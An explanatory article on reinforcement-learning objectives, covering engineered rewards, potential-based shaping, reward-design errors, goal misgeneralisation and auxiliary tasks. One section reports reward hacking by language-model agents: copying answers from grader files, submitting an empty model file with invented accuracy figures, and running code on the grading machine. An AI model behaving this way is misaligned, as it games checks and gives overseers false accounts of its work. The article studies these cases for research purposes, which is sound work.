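# Where a reinforcement-learning agent's objectives come from: engineered rewards, auxiliary tasks, intrinsic motivation, and random or adversarial objectives

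## What an objective is in reinforcement learning and how it enters training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents that play board games, steer robots and solve mathematics problems. In every case, a person or a program has to determine what earns the reward. Usually an engineer writes the rule by hand. Researchers have also computed rewards from how unexpected the agent's observations are, given the agent side problems to solve, and drawn its goals at random. Others have let a second learner choose the goals and rewarded it when the agent fails, or run computer searches for reward functions that work.

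The standard model consists of an agent and an environment. At each step, the agent picks an action in the environment's current state, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are separate attempts that run from a starting state to an end.

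Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, places the "critic", the mechanism that turns states into rewards, in the environment. He uses "agent" to mean only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, so the critic is part of the environment even when it is physically inside the animal or robot. He also notes that the mathematics takes the reward function as given. Any bounded function from states to numbers makes a well-posed problem, and the theory doesn't specify where the function should come from. Barto considers this a strength because the same algorithms can then be applied to very different problems. It also means that the choice of objective is entirely up to whoever sets up the problem.

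The agent does not simply maximise the next reward. It maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of all rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return if it starts there and follows that policy. The value of a state therefore equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

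### A corridor of five cells

A small example illustrates all of this. Five cells, numbered 0 to 4, lie in a row. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves left or right at each step, but moving left from cell 0 leaves it there. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

The best policy is to go right every time. From cell 3 the next move earns 1, so cell 3 has value 1. Cell 2 is a step further away and has value 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the same multiplication gives the cells before it. An agent that picks left or right by tossing a coin expects much less from the same cells:

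| Policy | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left or right at random | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.712 |

The discount makes the return smaller the longer the agent takes to reach the goal. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the same arrangement for robot tasks, with a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and notes that the best achievable value of a state then encodes the number of steps from there to the goal. If γ were 1, the value would not encode this, because every policy that eventually reached cell 4 would have a return of exactly 1, however many steps it took.

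### The designer's criterion and the agent's reward

The designer's criterion for judging the finished agent in the corridor is how quickly it gets to the far end. The agent has no access to this criterion and learns only from the reward. The reward and the criterion agree in the corridor, but can a designer always make them agree?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions. The hypothesis in their title, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards captures everything people mean by goals. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, and over gambles between histories, and they treat separately the case in which the preferences belong to a designer and the reward goes to someone else. Their theorem states that a reward depending only on the latest step,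 together with a discount that may also vary from step to step, can express the preferences if and only if five axioms hold. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility:

- the preferences rank any two gambles;
- they contain no cycles;
- mixing two gambles with the same third one does not change their order;
- between a better and a worse outcome there is always some gamble exactly as good as a given middle one.

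The fifth concerns time and requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories scale the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount.

Ordinary goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a designer wants the fastest taxi service whose average energy use stays under a cap. Plan B is fast but over the cap, and plan A is slower but under it, so the designer prefers A. The designer then considers mixing each plan half and half with a very frugal plan C. If both mixtures stay under the cap, the designer prefers the one containing B because it is faster, which reverses the original preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a case of this form to show that goals with constraints can violate the third axiom. Some of the other violations they discuss are milder, and the designer can fix them by letting the reward depend on more of the past.

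Even when a faithful reward exists, the designer may not have written it. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a language model writes several answers to a question, and a program, such as a suite of unit tests, gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training update then makes the answers that passed more likely and the others less likely, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model, but acknowledges that many instructions have no single exact check. The reliability of these rewards also depends on how much of the answer the program checks. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to replace every digit of a string according to a rule, but the checker examined only the end of the response. A correct answer therefore earned the same reward as a "hack",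 an answer that passes the check without being correct.

### Why a correct reward can be too rare to learn from

The corridor's reward does not have this flaw, but it is sparse. It is zero almost everywhere, so an untrained agent can reach it only by luck.

How long the luck takes is easy to work out. Let sᵢ be the average number of steps a randomly moving agent needs to get from cell i to cell i+1. In cell 0 half of its moves hit the wall, so s₀ = 2. In any later cell it spends one step, after which it is either in cell i+1 or back in cell i−1, and from there it must return to cell i and begin again:

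sᵢ = 1 + ½(sᵢ₋₁ + sᵢ), which gives sᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ + 2.

The four stretches of the corridor therefore take an average of 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, or 20 in total, while the best policy needs 4. A corridor of N moves takes N(N+1) steps on average, so a corridor of 100 moves takes 10,100. This average changes little if the walker always bounces off the end, as in the lecture notes *Markov Chains 2* (2020), where it is N², or 10,000 steps.

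The agent learns nothing from those steps. A common learning rule keeps an estimate for each action in each cell and, after every move, shifts that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next cell. If all estimates start at 0 and all rewards so far are 0, every correction is also 0. The first success changes only the estimate for stepping right from cell 3. The estimate for stepping right from cell 2 changes only when the agent later takes that step, and the information spreads backwards in this way, one cell at a time. Language models can stall for the same reason. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) describes a widely used method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so a question contributes nothing to the update if every sampled answer fails.

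A computer can simulate ten thousand steps easily. Sparse reward is a serious problem because most tasks, unlike this corridor, don't let the agent wander for as long as it likes. If each episode of the 100-move corridor is limited to 100 steps, the random agent succeeds only if it goes right every time, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) gives the same calculation for a chain of N states, where a random policy reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1) per episode. The usual remedy, mixing some random actions into an otherwise greedy policy, does not help, because before the first reward the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) puts the expected learning time of such "dithering" on a chain task at the order of 2^N episodes.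 An agent that assumes untried actions yield high reward, and so deliberately seeks them out, needs at most N episodes.

The share of moves that earn reward is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) shows this on a map with 101 connections, three of which lead to the goal. Closing up to four of the unrewarded connections raises the share that are rewarded, so the task gets easier by that measure, but the agent reached the goal less often in 200,000 steps of random exploration.

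"Sparse" also covers two different conditions, reward that comes late and reward that few courses of action earn. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separated them in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent chooses a sequence of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the starting distance from the target and with the number of spatial dimensions, but it does not grow with the number of time steps. By their formula, an agent whose initial aim is off by five target radii instead of four needs more than fifty times as long to learn. Late reward only adds a phase in which the agent, already hitting the target, straightens its path. The model makes learning easier in some respects, because it averages over all possible episodes, which removes sampling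 noise, and the target does not react to the agent's actions. In the corridor with a time limit, both conditions occur because adding cells delays the reward and shrinks the share of action sequences that earn it. If the result carries over, the shrinking share causes most of the slowdown.

According to the survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), tasks with sparse rewards are almost impossible to solve through undirected exploration, so designers commonly add a denser reward to the task's own.

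### Four routes into training

An added objective can enter training at different points, and where it enters matters as much as who or what chose it. For example, a randomly drawn function could serve as the reward itself or as an auxiliary task, with very different effects on behaviour.

An objective can enter training as the reward the agent learns to maximise. The policy update then works towards that objective, so it changes the agent's actions directly. It also changes the training data, because an agent that acts differently visits different states. If the agent is a neural network, its features change too, because training uses the errors made in pursuing the reward to adjust the internal layers as well as the output. The designer can choose a reward that differs from the criterion they use to judge the agent. The optimal reward framework starts from this freedom and searches for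 the reward under which a limited agent does best by the designer's criterion.

**An objective can enter as a bonus** added to the main reward. The agent then maximises r + βb, where r is the main reward, b the bonus and β its weight. Barto stresses that the learning process works the same way wherever a reward signal comes from, and he counts an "exploration bonus" as one form of intrinsic reward. A bonus therefore affects the agent's actions, data and features just as the main reward does. It can also draw the agent away from the task. Suppose the designer of the corridor adds 0.5 for every entry into cell 1, meaning to encourage a good start. Walking straight to the end now returns 0.5 + 0.729 = 1.229, but stepping in and out of cell 1 forever returns 0.5/(1 − 0.81), about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches cell 4. Some bonuses avoid this problem. Potential-based shaping, for example,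 rewards progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

An objective can enter training **as an extra loss on shared features**. A loss is a measure of error that training reduces. The designer gives the network a second output for an auxiliary task, such as predicting the next camera image, and trains the network on the sum of the two losses. Both outputs use the same internal layers, so the auxiliary task directly changes the features those layers compute. It adds nothing to the return, and it affects the agent's actions, and therefore its data, only through those features. An agent that views the corridor through a camera could learn to tell the cells apart during the 20 steps before its first reward, but this would not make it more likely to go right.

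**An objective can enter training as a practice goal that changes from episode to episode.** The policy takes the goal as an input alongside the state. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines a goal by a vector that identifies it, its own reward function, and a rule for how far ahead its returns extend. *A tale of two goals* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which each episode starts with a chosen state and goal, and the reward depends on that goal until the episode ends. Such goals change the agent's actions directly, but they mainly change the data, because different goals send the agent to different places. The features then change as a result, as they do with any reward. In the corridor, a random agent needs 2 steps on average to reach cell 1 and 6 to reach cell 2, so goals close to the start yield a first success long before cell 4 does. Hindsight relabelling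 also lets the agent learn more from failures. If the agent aimed for cell 4 and got only as far as cell 2, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as a success at reaching cell 2. Vastola and Rajan found a related benefit without a planned sequence of goals. In their model, learning time grew polynomially instead of exponentially when the target varied widely between episodes and the agent could observe features that predicted where it would be.

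## The main reward that engineers write

An engineer who writes the main reward assumes some version of Sutton's reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

Bowling and colleagues gave the hypothesis a form that one can prove or refute. In their account, a designer prefers policy A to policy B if, from some number of steps onwards, the designer always prefers the mix of histories that A produces. The hypothesis holds for these preferences if some reward and some discount put all policies in the same order. The five axioms guarantee this, and they also give every history h a worth u(h), with the empty history worth 0, such that

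u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t·h is the history h with one step t added at the front. In the corridor, a history that reaches cell 4 on its k-th move is worth 0.9 to the power k−1. One extra move at the start multiplies this by 0.9, so for that move r = 0 and γ = 0.9. The preferences fix the rewards up to a positive scale factor, and they fix the discount as well. The discount is therefore part of the goal, although engineers usually tune it like a setting of the algorithm.

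The four classical axioms already guarantee one kind of reward, equal to the change each step makes in the value of the history so far. Computing it may require remembering the entire history. The fifth axiom, about time, allows the reward to depend only on the latest step. Suppose a designer wants two switches in opposite positions and doesn't mind which one is up. A reward based on both switches' positions can express this goal, but one based only on the latest flip can't, because the right position for the second switch depends on what the agent did with the first.

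When the designer and the agent are different parties, the preferences concern what the designer observes, which may include things the agent's sensors miss. The theorem still holds, with the designer's histories in place of the agent's. The designer computes each reward, applies the discounts accumulated so far and sends the result to the agent, which only has to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward from the preferences, but few engineers have the complete ranking of histories it needs.

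### What engineers put in the reward

One well-known case in *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) is the Go program AlphaGo, which received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Even for this simple reward, the developers had to choose a rule set, because Go's rule sets score some rare positions differently and they needed one that a computer could apply.

For the team video game Dota, OpenAI's reward was a weighted sum of many signals from the game. Dota experts chose the weights at the start, and the developers adjusted them a handful of times. An agent they trained on wins and losses alone learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway. Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo earned reward for progress along the track and lost some for leaving the track or hitting a wall. An agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it and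 safely collect the reward for progress, so the developers added a reward for overtaking. Simulated robots get similar mixtures. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard walking task whose reward combines staying upright, moving forward and a penalty for effort.

The Dota and Gran Turismo rewards include terms for things that the designer values mainly as steps towards something else. These terms speed up learning, but they can also change which behaviour is best.

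### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, as Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

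In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 for entering cell 1 had the same flaw, and giving 0.5 for every move to the right doesn't fix it. With that change, walking straight to cell 4 returns 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729, or about 2.45. Stepping back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever returns 2.63, as before. Walking to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 returns even more, about 3.08. The agent collects the bonus for the same progress repeatedly because there is no penalty for moving back.

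Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for every move from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

An agent that climbs to a higher potential gains, and it loses when it comes down again. To see why the best policy survives, add up the discounted extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

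(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂), and so on each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. After T moves, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the path never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. For a random start, that amount is the average potential of the starting states, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The order of the policies stays the same, and near-best policies stay near-best.

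The ideal potential for the corridor is the value of each cell under the best policy, which is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. Φ(4) is 0 because the episode ends there and no further reward follows.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping reward F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 back to 0 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.154 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | −0.171 | −0.171 |
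| 3 back to 2 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

Bumping into the wall in cell 0 gives a reward of −0.073. Every correct move gives exactly 0 and every mistake gives a negative reward immediately, so the agent no longer has to reach cell 4 before it can learn. If all its estimates start at 0 and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it makes each mistake at most once. After four mistakes it walks straight to the end. Walking straight now returns 0 and wandering forever returns −0.729, so the gap between them is the same as before shaping.

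A designer who knew the true values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid on which only 80% of its moves went as intended. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps left, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A poor guess can slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best.

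Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, attributes the faster learning to the agent's initial estimates. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates are the potentials. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this equivalence concerns learners that keep a table of estimates and cautions against assuming it for neural networks.

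The guarantee holds only if the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T), where T is the number of moves in the episode, does not depend on what the agent did. Designers usually ensure this by setting the potential of every final state to 0. If the designer of the corridor left Φ(4) at −2, the last move would earn −1.8 in total. Walking straight would return about −1.31 and never finishing would return −0.729, so the best policy would avoid the goal. Bahrpeyma adds that the potential may change during training, provided that each move uses the old state's potential as it was when the agent left and the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived.

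Ng and colleagues also proved that any change not of this form, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy the best one in some environment. A designer who adds some other bonus has to rely on knowledge of the particular task.

### Trial and error

Most reward design is less principled than this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function. 92% had used trial and error, adjusting the reward after watching what the agent learned. An earlier survey of research on self-driving cars found the same method in every paper it covered.

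Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The designer judges the agent by how many of its 200 steps it spends not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

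In a first set of experiments, they compared 5,196 such reward functions, training ten agents on each and scoring them by the criterion. They then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the reward functions again. The two rankings hardly agreed, which suggests that how good a reward function is depends on the algorithm's settings. The correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.07 when the discount changed from 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. One reward function kept agents fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps over the whole of training with a discount of 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount of 0.8. Comparisons between four algorithms on 107 reward functions gave correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

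Changing the discount can change both which policy is best and how quickly the agent finds it, so the results for the discount mix two effects. The learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, so its low correlation is clearer evidence that a reward can work well for one learner and fail with another. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. It undermines comparisons between algorithms because researchers often tune the reward on one algorithm and then use the same reward to test others.

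They also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward for the same task. The task's own sparse reward would have worked, but 97% of participants shaped it anyway. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the final reward failed the task in at least one placement of food and water. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under those rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever.

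Most participants (83%) made the mistake of choosing rewards by asking how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Because rewards add up, an agent may earn more by staying indefinitely in a mildly good state than by making the effort to reach an excellent one. The naive bonus in the corridor fails for the same reason.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of the 22 participants to whom the test applied had overfitted their reward. This number is less firm because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the participant had used none of the three. These results also all come from a single toy task, though mistakes in such a simple task give little reason to expect fewer in a complicated one.

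Several remedies exist. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) offer eight sanity checks that a designer can apply to a reward before choosing an algorithm. Some teams have a program search for a reward or a language model write one. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) let users specify either a goal or a reward function. Users did about equally well with both but overwhelmingly preferred goals.

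### The written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes, an agent might do better not to take the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice is thinking only of grass and dirt paths when she rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover, and drives straight through it.

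Their key assumption is that Alice chose a reward that works well in the environment she was thinking of. In symbols, the probability that she writes the reward w̃ when she really wants w* is proportional to

exp(β × the return under w* of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training).

The number β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random, and with a large β she almost always picks one of the best. From this model of the designer, the robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each possible w*, given the w̃ it received.

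Suppose the robot starts by considering it equally likely that lava is harmless or that driving through it loses 100 points. Alice's training map has no lava. Whatever reward she wrote, the resulting behaviour would score the same under both possibilities, so her choice gives the robot no evidence about lava and the odds stay at one to one. On a new map, a short cut through lava would gain 5 points by saving time. A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the short cut. A robot that averages over the two possibilities expects the short cut to lose 45 points overall, so it goes round. If the training map had contained lava and Alice had still written no penalty, the odds would have shifted towards lava being harmless.

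The full calculation takes a lot of computing, because the robot must consider every other reward Alice could have written and work out the behaviour each would produce. In one approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot works out the best behaviour for the written reward on the training map, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. Combined with cautious planning, the method did substantially better in their grid-world tests than following the reward literally, even when the designer had provided no sensor for lava.

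Inverse reward design needs the reward to be right in the training environment, and the experiment by Booth and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often it would be. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the participants' rewards encoded the task, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for the method, since many rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But 17% failed even in the easy layouts, and a robot set to trust those designers heavily would have drawn confident but false conclusions about what they wanted.

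### Agents that exploit their rewards and tests

Agents often exploit gaps in the reward or the test, which researchers call reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts in the measurement instead of improving the intended outcome. The racing agent that trailed its opponent exploited an omission in a hand-written reward. Language models that write and run code have more ways to do this, because the program that checks their answers may be on the same computer.

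*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often language models use such openings. It gave 13 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, multi-step jobs such as analysing server logs or building a small prediction model. Each job had an honest solution and at least one shortcut, and the instructions didn't mention monitoring or forbid shortcuts. When asked to search a large log for certain records, OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a grader file containing the answers, and copied them. In another job, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures.

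Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model did only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the true rate for a model that scored 0% could be a few per cent. In 72% of the exploits, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in its written reasoning, often by presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Simple changes to the environment, such as putting the grader's files out of the agent's reach, cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

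The most telling comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which were built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from worked examples after its initial training, exploited 0.6% of tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, exploited 13.9%. That fits the idea that training on checkable rewards teaches a model to aim at passing the check. But the two models differ in all their later training, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. *EvalSafetyGap* calls the result suggestive and does not conclude from differences between models that larger ones cheat more.

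Newer models still do this. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faults in computer systems, grades suspicious behaviour by severity. The mildest grade covers searching for solution files, which usually doesn't affect the outcome. A more serious grade covers deliberate strategies for passing the checks, such as restoring a service temporarily when the task calls for a lasting repair. The top grade covers strategies of this kind that succeed. In an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the machine that did the grading.

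Nobody was training these models during the tests, so they earned no reward for passing a check. Some still made a considerable effort to pass it. Whatever caused them to do so was already in place when training ended.

### Whether the reward settles the agent's goal

It is natural to assume that an agent trained on a reward ends up with that reward as its goal. A short argument suggests otherwise:

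1. Training selects policies that earn a high return in the training environments.
2. Several different goals lead to equally high returns there.
3. So the reward alone does not determine which of these goals the agent pursues elsewhere.

In the corridor, "reach the rewarded cell" and "go right" produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. If the agent starts in the middle of a new corridor with the reward at the left end, only "reach the rewarded cell" succeeds.

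Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same optimal policies in every environment, so it makes no practical difference which one describes the agent. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two goals lead to the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment still acts capably but earns little reward because it behaves as if it were maximising something other than that reward. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent earns plenty of reward, but in a way the designer dislikes.

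The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner and ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere.

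An agent that appears to pursue a goal may only be following fixed responses. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by comparing the two explanations of an agent's path. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that reliably went to the target's old location was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised a route and then got lost, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is feasible only in tiny worlds, so for the video games the goals remain an interpretation of behaviour.

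These experiments support the second premise, but they also show how much it depends on the training environments. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, by contrast, relied on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. A designer can therefore rule out a wrong goal by including situations in which it fails, but only if the designer or some automatic procedure identifies those situations.

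When a reward is consistent with several goals, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must come from the network and the way it learns. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

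The first premise needs a qualification, because training finds policies that are good enough, not perfect. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequence in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and a wrong one require different behaviour in only 2% of training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.02 on average, so it passes if training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best possible return.

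That result describes what can happen in training, but training can do better. The CoinRun agents improved a great deal when only 2% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that the risk disappears if an adversary chooses the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return, and training keeps that shortfall small. In their experiments, agents trained with methods based on this idea pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained in the standard way, but the methods did not always prevent it. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels the adversary finds, and Booth's participants wrote rewards that were wrong in levels like these.

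The argument also depends on the agent having one goal, but the CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different stand-ins for the coin from the same reward. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns to predict the return and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues gave the game an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic assigned the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. The actor reached the wall 114 times and walked through it each time.

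In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued more generally that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up litter will tend to develop dispositions concerning litter. It has no special reason to care about the reward itself, unless thoughts about reward were already steering its actions when the reward arrived. On this view, a designer should choose a reward for the motives it is likely to produce, much as Steven Byrnes hopes to do by copying the signals behind human social instincts.

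Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, replied that this underrates how training selects between policies. If an agent understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will do better than a policy of trying to do the task, because doing the task won't always earn the most reward when the reward is flawed. Training that keeps raising the return should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Turner's claim also fits some agents better than others. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is designed to pursue predicted reward.

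CoinRun fits Turner's account. The coin was still worth 10 points in the new levels, and the agent ran past it. But a small network that sees only the screen cannot represent that it is in training or that a program is scoring it, so we can't infer from this experiment what a more knowledgeable agent would do. The language models in Thaman's benchmark are closer to what Christiano describes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and worked out what would satisfy it. Turner could answer that training had only strengthened a habit of satisfying checkers, which is different from wanting reward. We would need a test in which passing the check and earning the reward require different actions to distinguish the two, and none of these experiments includes one.

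## Auxiliary tasks that shape what the agent represents

The agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line did so because of how their network had learned to process images. A designer can influence that processing without changing the reward by also training the same network on auxiliary tasks.

Such problems are auxiliary tasks. If θ stands for the parameters of the shared layers, and φ₁ and φ₂ for those of the main and auxiliary outputs, training reduces the combined loss

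L = L_main(θ, φ₁) + λ·L_aux(θ, φ₂),

where the weight λ sets how much the auxiliary task counts. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, stress that only performance on the main task matters in this arrangement. Progress on the auxiliary task is useful only if it leaves behind features that the main task can use.

An auxiliary task can have the same objective as an intrinsic bonus, such as "change the pixels in this region". Suppose the agent in the corridor sees through a camera, and stepping into cell 1 switches a lamp on or off, which changes one patch of the image. If the designer adds 0.5 to the reward for every change, the result is the same as with the earlier bonus for entering cell 1, and the best policy is to keep switching the lamp on and off forever.

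If the designer makes the same objective an auxiliary task, the network learns a second set of action values that estimate how much the patch will change after each action. These values also end up highest for stepping in and out of cell 1, but the agent never uses them to choose an action. The best policy is still to go right, and the auxiliary task only adds features that represent where the lamp switch is.

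Some agents combine an auxiliary task with intrinsic motivation. The agent in *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) learns to predict its environment, and its policy also receives a bonus for reducing the uncertainty of those predictions. Without the bonus, the policy would not be rewarded for seeking out what the agent cannot yet predict.

### The UNREAL agent

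The best-known agent with auxiliary tasks is DeepMind's UNREAL, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016). It extends A3C, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and learn from each stretch of experience once. A convolutional network turns each screen image into features, and a layer with memory combines them over time. UNREAL also keeps the latest 2,000 steps in a replay buffer and trains extra outputs on samples from it.

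In pixel control, the designer divides the middle of the screen into a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The pseudo-reward for a cell is the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell, an extra output estimates the total discounted change that would follow each action if the agent then tried to change that cell as much as possible. The agent never behaves that way, so the output must be trained on actions from a different policy. Q-learning allows this because its target uses the best next action, whether or not the agent took it.

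Feature control uses the network's own hidden units instead of pixels and learns, for each unit, how to activate it as strongly as possible. Jaderberg and colleagues report a preliminary gain from feature control on one game level, but their finished agent doesn't include it.

In reward prediction, the agent sees three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. A random agent in the corridor earns a reward on about one step in 20, so a predictor that always answered "zero" would be right about 95% of the time and would learn nothing useful. UNREAL therefore takes half of its samples from moments just before a reward. This skewed sampling would distort a value estimate, but it does no harm here because the reward predictor isn't used to choose actions.

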